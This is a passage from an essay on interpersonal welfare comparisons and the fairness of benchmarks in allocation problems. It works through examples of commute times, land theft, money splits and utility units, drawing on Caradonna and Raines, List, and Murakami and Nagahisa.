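A benchmark can avoid the conflict because it need not be efficient. A state in which nobody works and everyone has the same small ration is free of envy. When a planner improves on that state, the outcome may contain envy, and the planner would then want to know how much. The claim that Oskar envies Vera more than the surgeon envies the neighbour compares the sizes of two people's gains, so it fails the test. Caradonna and Raines suggest that comparable utilities could be used to measure the total envy in an allocation, which the usual yes-or-no criterion can't do.

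### Minutes and thefts

The planner can measure with a clock that Farah's trip is 40 minutes longer than Nell's. To conclude that Farah is worse off, the planner must also show that the extra minutes are a burden to her, which she may deny if she enjoys the drive, and that nothing else in her life makes up for them. Showing the latter requires comparing her overall welfare with Nell's.

Some planners set weights on the principle that people are entitled to similar access to the city centre. A planner who does this needs to compare only travel times. Someone might object that a person who chose a distant house with a large garden has no such entitlement, but neither side would need to measure happiness to argue its case.

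Claims about history also involve no utilities. If Tomas's field is small because someone stole half of it from his grandparents, that is a reason to call today's allocation unfair, whatever utility scales the planner uses. Gauthier's proviso doesn't need interpersonal comparison either, since it compares how Tomas fares with how he would have fared without Mira.

The planner can often work out a remedy without interpersonal comparisons too. Returning the land requires none, and if a road now covers it, the planner can look for the sum that Tomas would find as good as having the land back. The planner does need comparisons when there isn't enough to compensate everyone and someone must decide whose loss was worse. A historical test also doesn't cover bad luck. If a flood had destroyed half the field, Tomas would be just as poor, though nobody would have wronged him.

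### What is left of the remark

Elokda and colleagues' remark is true of a planner who knows only utilities. Their model multiplies each driver's discomfort by a private measure of urgency, so such a planner cannot compare drivers' minutes. But a planner can use a map to establish the longer trips that Elokda and colleagues give as an example of inequity.

They could defend the remark by holding that fairness is ultimately about welfare, and that minutes, bundles and thefts matter only as signs of it. This view is respectable but awkward to combine with non-comparability, because the two together imply that no benchmark is fair or unfair, so the planner could never recommend one on grounds of fairness. Someone who holds the view has more reason to look for a way of comparing welfare than to accept that the starting point can't be called fair or unfair.

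Owen's split of the $100 gives the rich person $54.40. The most natural objection is that the poor person needs the money more, but that claim requires an interpersonal comparison. On Owen's scales, one more dollar adds 1 to the rich person's utility and about 0.007 to the poor person's, which seems to favour the rich person. Multiplying the poor person's utility by 1,000 turns 0.007 into 7 and reverses the comparison, and neither scale is the right one.

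Several other complaints pass:

- The poor person has less money to begin with and gets the smaller share of the new money.
- The poor person would rather have the rich person's share, and the rich person wouldn't want to swap.
- The poor person would prefer an equal split of the $100.

A defender of the split can accept all of these and reply that money is the wrong thing to look at, because Nash welfare measures proportional gains. So the disagreement is about what the two people should share fairly, and it would continue even if both sides agreed that welfare can't be compared between people.

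The critic also has to say what counts as a bundle. If it is each person's share of the $100, only a 50-50 split is free of envy. If it is everything each person owns, no division removes the envy, and giving the poor person the whole $100 narrows the gap the most. The first definition corresponds to using the status quo as the benchmark, and the second to using zero holdings. So even without comparing welfare, the critic must decide whether to count the rich person's fortune.

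### How evidence runs out

If Farah has a longer trip than Nell but a larger garden, a planner can't tell whether she is worse off overall without some basis for comparing their welfare.

List argues that interpersonal comparisons are possible even though no amount of evidence about behaviour can settle them. He draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, yet disagree about what they mean. People still translate successfully because long-standing conventions select one manual. Similarly, two assignments of utilities can fit all the evidence but disagree about who is better off. List suggests two non-arbitrary ways to choose between them, which are to give moral significance to particular states of affairs or to assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, such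 as reported satisfaction or signs of stress.

The planner can align the two farmers' welfare scales by finding states that everyone agrees are equally good for both. One such state gives the scales a shared zero but no common unit. A second also gives them a common unit, so all levels and gains become comparable.

Suppose having no water is equally bad for Mira and Tomas. If plan A is also equally good for both, Mira's utilities for plans A and B become 1 and 0.5, and Tomas's become 1 and 3.33. The total is higher under B, by 3.83 to 2. If instead plan B is equally good for both, Mira's utilities are 2 and 1, and Tomas's are 0.3 and 1. The total is then higher under A, by 2.3 to 2.

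In both versions, closing the channel leaves the farmers equally badly off only because the planner assumed it. Defining the benchmark as the state where everyone is equally well off makes it fair by stipulation. To test the benchmark's fairness by comparing the farmers' welfare, the planner has to anchor the welfare scales to something other than the benchmark.

### Imagining oneself as someone else

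Kenneth Arrow used the term "extended sympathy" for judgements such as "it is better to be Nell with a 20-minute trip than Farah with a 60-minute one." The person judging imagines having Farah's tastes as well as her trip. Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen formalized such judgements as extended preferences, which rank every pairing of a person with a situation.

Murakami and Nagahisa place three conditions on an observer's extended preferences over bundles of goods. The observer must rank any one person's bundles as that person does. Continuous utility functions must represent the ranking. Some feasible allocation must give everyone something and leave everyone equally well off. Without the third condition, a planner who favours the worst off could accept an allocation in which some people have nothing and the observer still counts them as no worse off than the rest.

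Extended preferences allow comparisons of welfare levels but not of gains. An observer can rank being Farah below being Nell without a view on whether Farah would gain more than Nell from ten saved minutes. A planner can therefore use extended preferences for maximin or leximin but not to add up welfare.

Murakami and Nagahisa prove that no allocation is best for the worst off under every extended preference that satisfies the three conditions. If an allocation is best under one, there is another under which it is not. Two observers can both respect all of Vera's and Oskar's preferences and still disagree about which of the two is worse off.

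Murakami and Nagahisa narrow the choice by starting from a rule that many economists consider fair, in which everyone gets the same budget and trades at market prices. They show that the resulting allocation is best for the worst off exactly when the observer judges people's welfare by the market value of what they have. So anyone who accepts the equal-budget market as fair and also wants to favour the worst off must treat wealth at those prices as welfare.

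The comparison of welfare is useful for showing what people who favour equal budgets must believe. It can't justify equal budgets as a benchmark, though, because it was derived from the judgement that equal budgets are fair, so it gives no further reason to someone who doubts that judgement.

### Indices of income, health and opportunity

The planner could compare something more tangible than welfare. John Rawls proposed an index of primary goods, things everyone has reason to want, such as income and basic liberties. Sen proposed capabilities, or what people are able to do and be. List says that comparing incomes is unproblematic but perhaps morally irrelevant, and that access to health care or education may matter more in some contexts.

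An index is easy to apply when one person is ahead in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that we can read as being about income and health. Ann has one unit of each and Bob has two of each, so Ann is worse off on any sensible index. In another distribution, Ann has one unit of income and two of health, and Bob has the reverse. Who is worse off then depends on the weights, as it does for Farah with her long trip and large garden.

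An index that weights goods the same way for everyone can conflict with people's preferences. If income and health each have a weight of 1, moving Ann from 2 units of income and 1 of health to 1 of income and 2.5 of health raises her index from 3 to 3.5, although she may prefer what she had. A planner who takes the weights from Ann's own preferences avoids this, but then needs reference prices or a reference bundle to put her on the same scale as Bob. An index lets the planner compare both levels and gains between people, but adopting it leaves open whether a person with a higher index is better off.

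### A common unit without a common zero

For Caradonna and Raines, adding t common units to state x gives a state φₜ(x) in which everyone's utility is t higher:

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

If we add a constant to Farah's utility, it appears on both sides of the equation, which still holds. The unit therefore fixes each person's utility only up to a constant, which can differ between people. The planner can use the unit to compare gains but not levels, so can't use it to show that Farah is worse off than Nell under the benchmark. To compare levels, the planner would also need one state in which everyone is equally well off, and could then measure each person's utility from there.

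There is also no common unit if, in some state, no change would raise everyone's utility. In other cases, there may be several. Suppose Nell and Farah are drivers who each care only about the length of their own trip. Each row of the table uses a different unit, and each unit satisfies the equation for both of them.

| What one added unit does to both trips | Utility of a trip of m minutes | Farah's gain, 60 to 50 minutes | Nell's gain, 20 to 10 minutes |
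|---|---|---|---|
| shortens them by the same number of minutes | −m | 10 | 10 |
| shortens them by the same proportion | −log m | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| lowers their squares by the same amount | −m² | 1,100 | 300 |

Saving ten minutes could be worth the same to both drivers, more to Nell, or more to Farah. Each driver's preferences are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to determine which is true.

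A larger and more varied group leaves fewer possibilities. For people who choose among lotteries over sums of money according to expected utility, Caradonna and Raines show that every common unit gives person i a utility of the form

vᵢ / bᵢ or (1/a) × log(a·vᵢ + bᵢ).

Here vᵢ is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that is 0 at the smallest prize, and the numbers a and bᵢ come from the choice of unit.

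This result links units to benchmarks. If a is positive, adding the logarithms ranks lotteries the same way as multiplying the terms vᵢ + bᵢ/a. That product is Nash welfare with person i's benchmark set bᵢ/a below the smallest prize, measured on i's own scale. The other form, vᵢ / bᵢ, gives the weighted sum that Nash welfare approaches as the benchmark moves down without limit. A planner who uses one of these units to judge whether a benchmark is fair has therefore adopted another benchmark, and would have to defend that one too.
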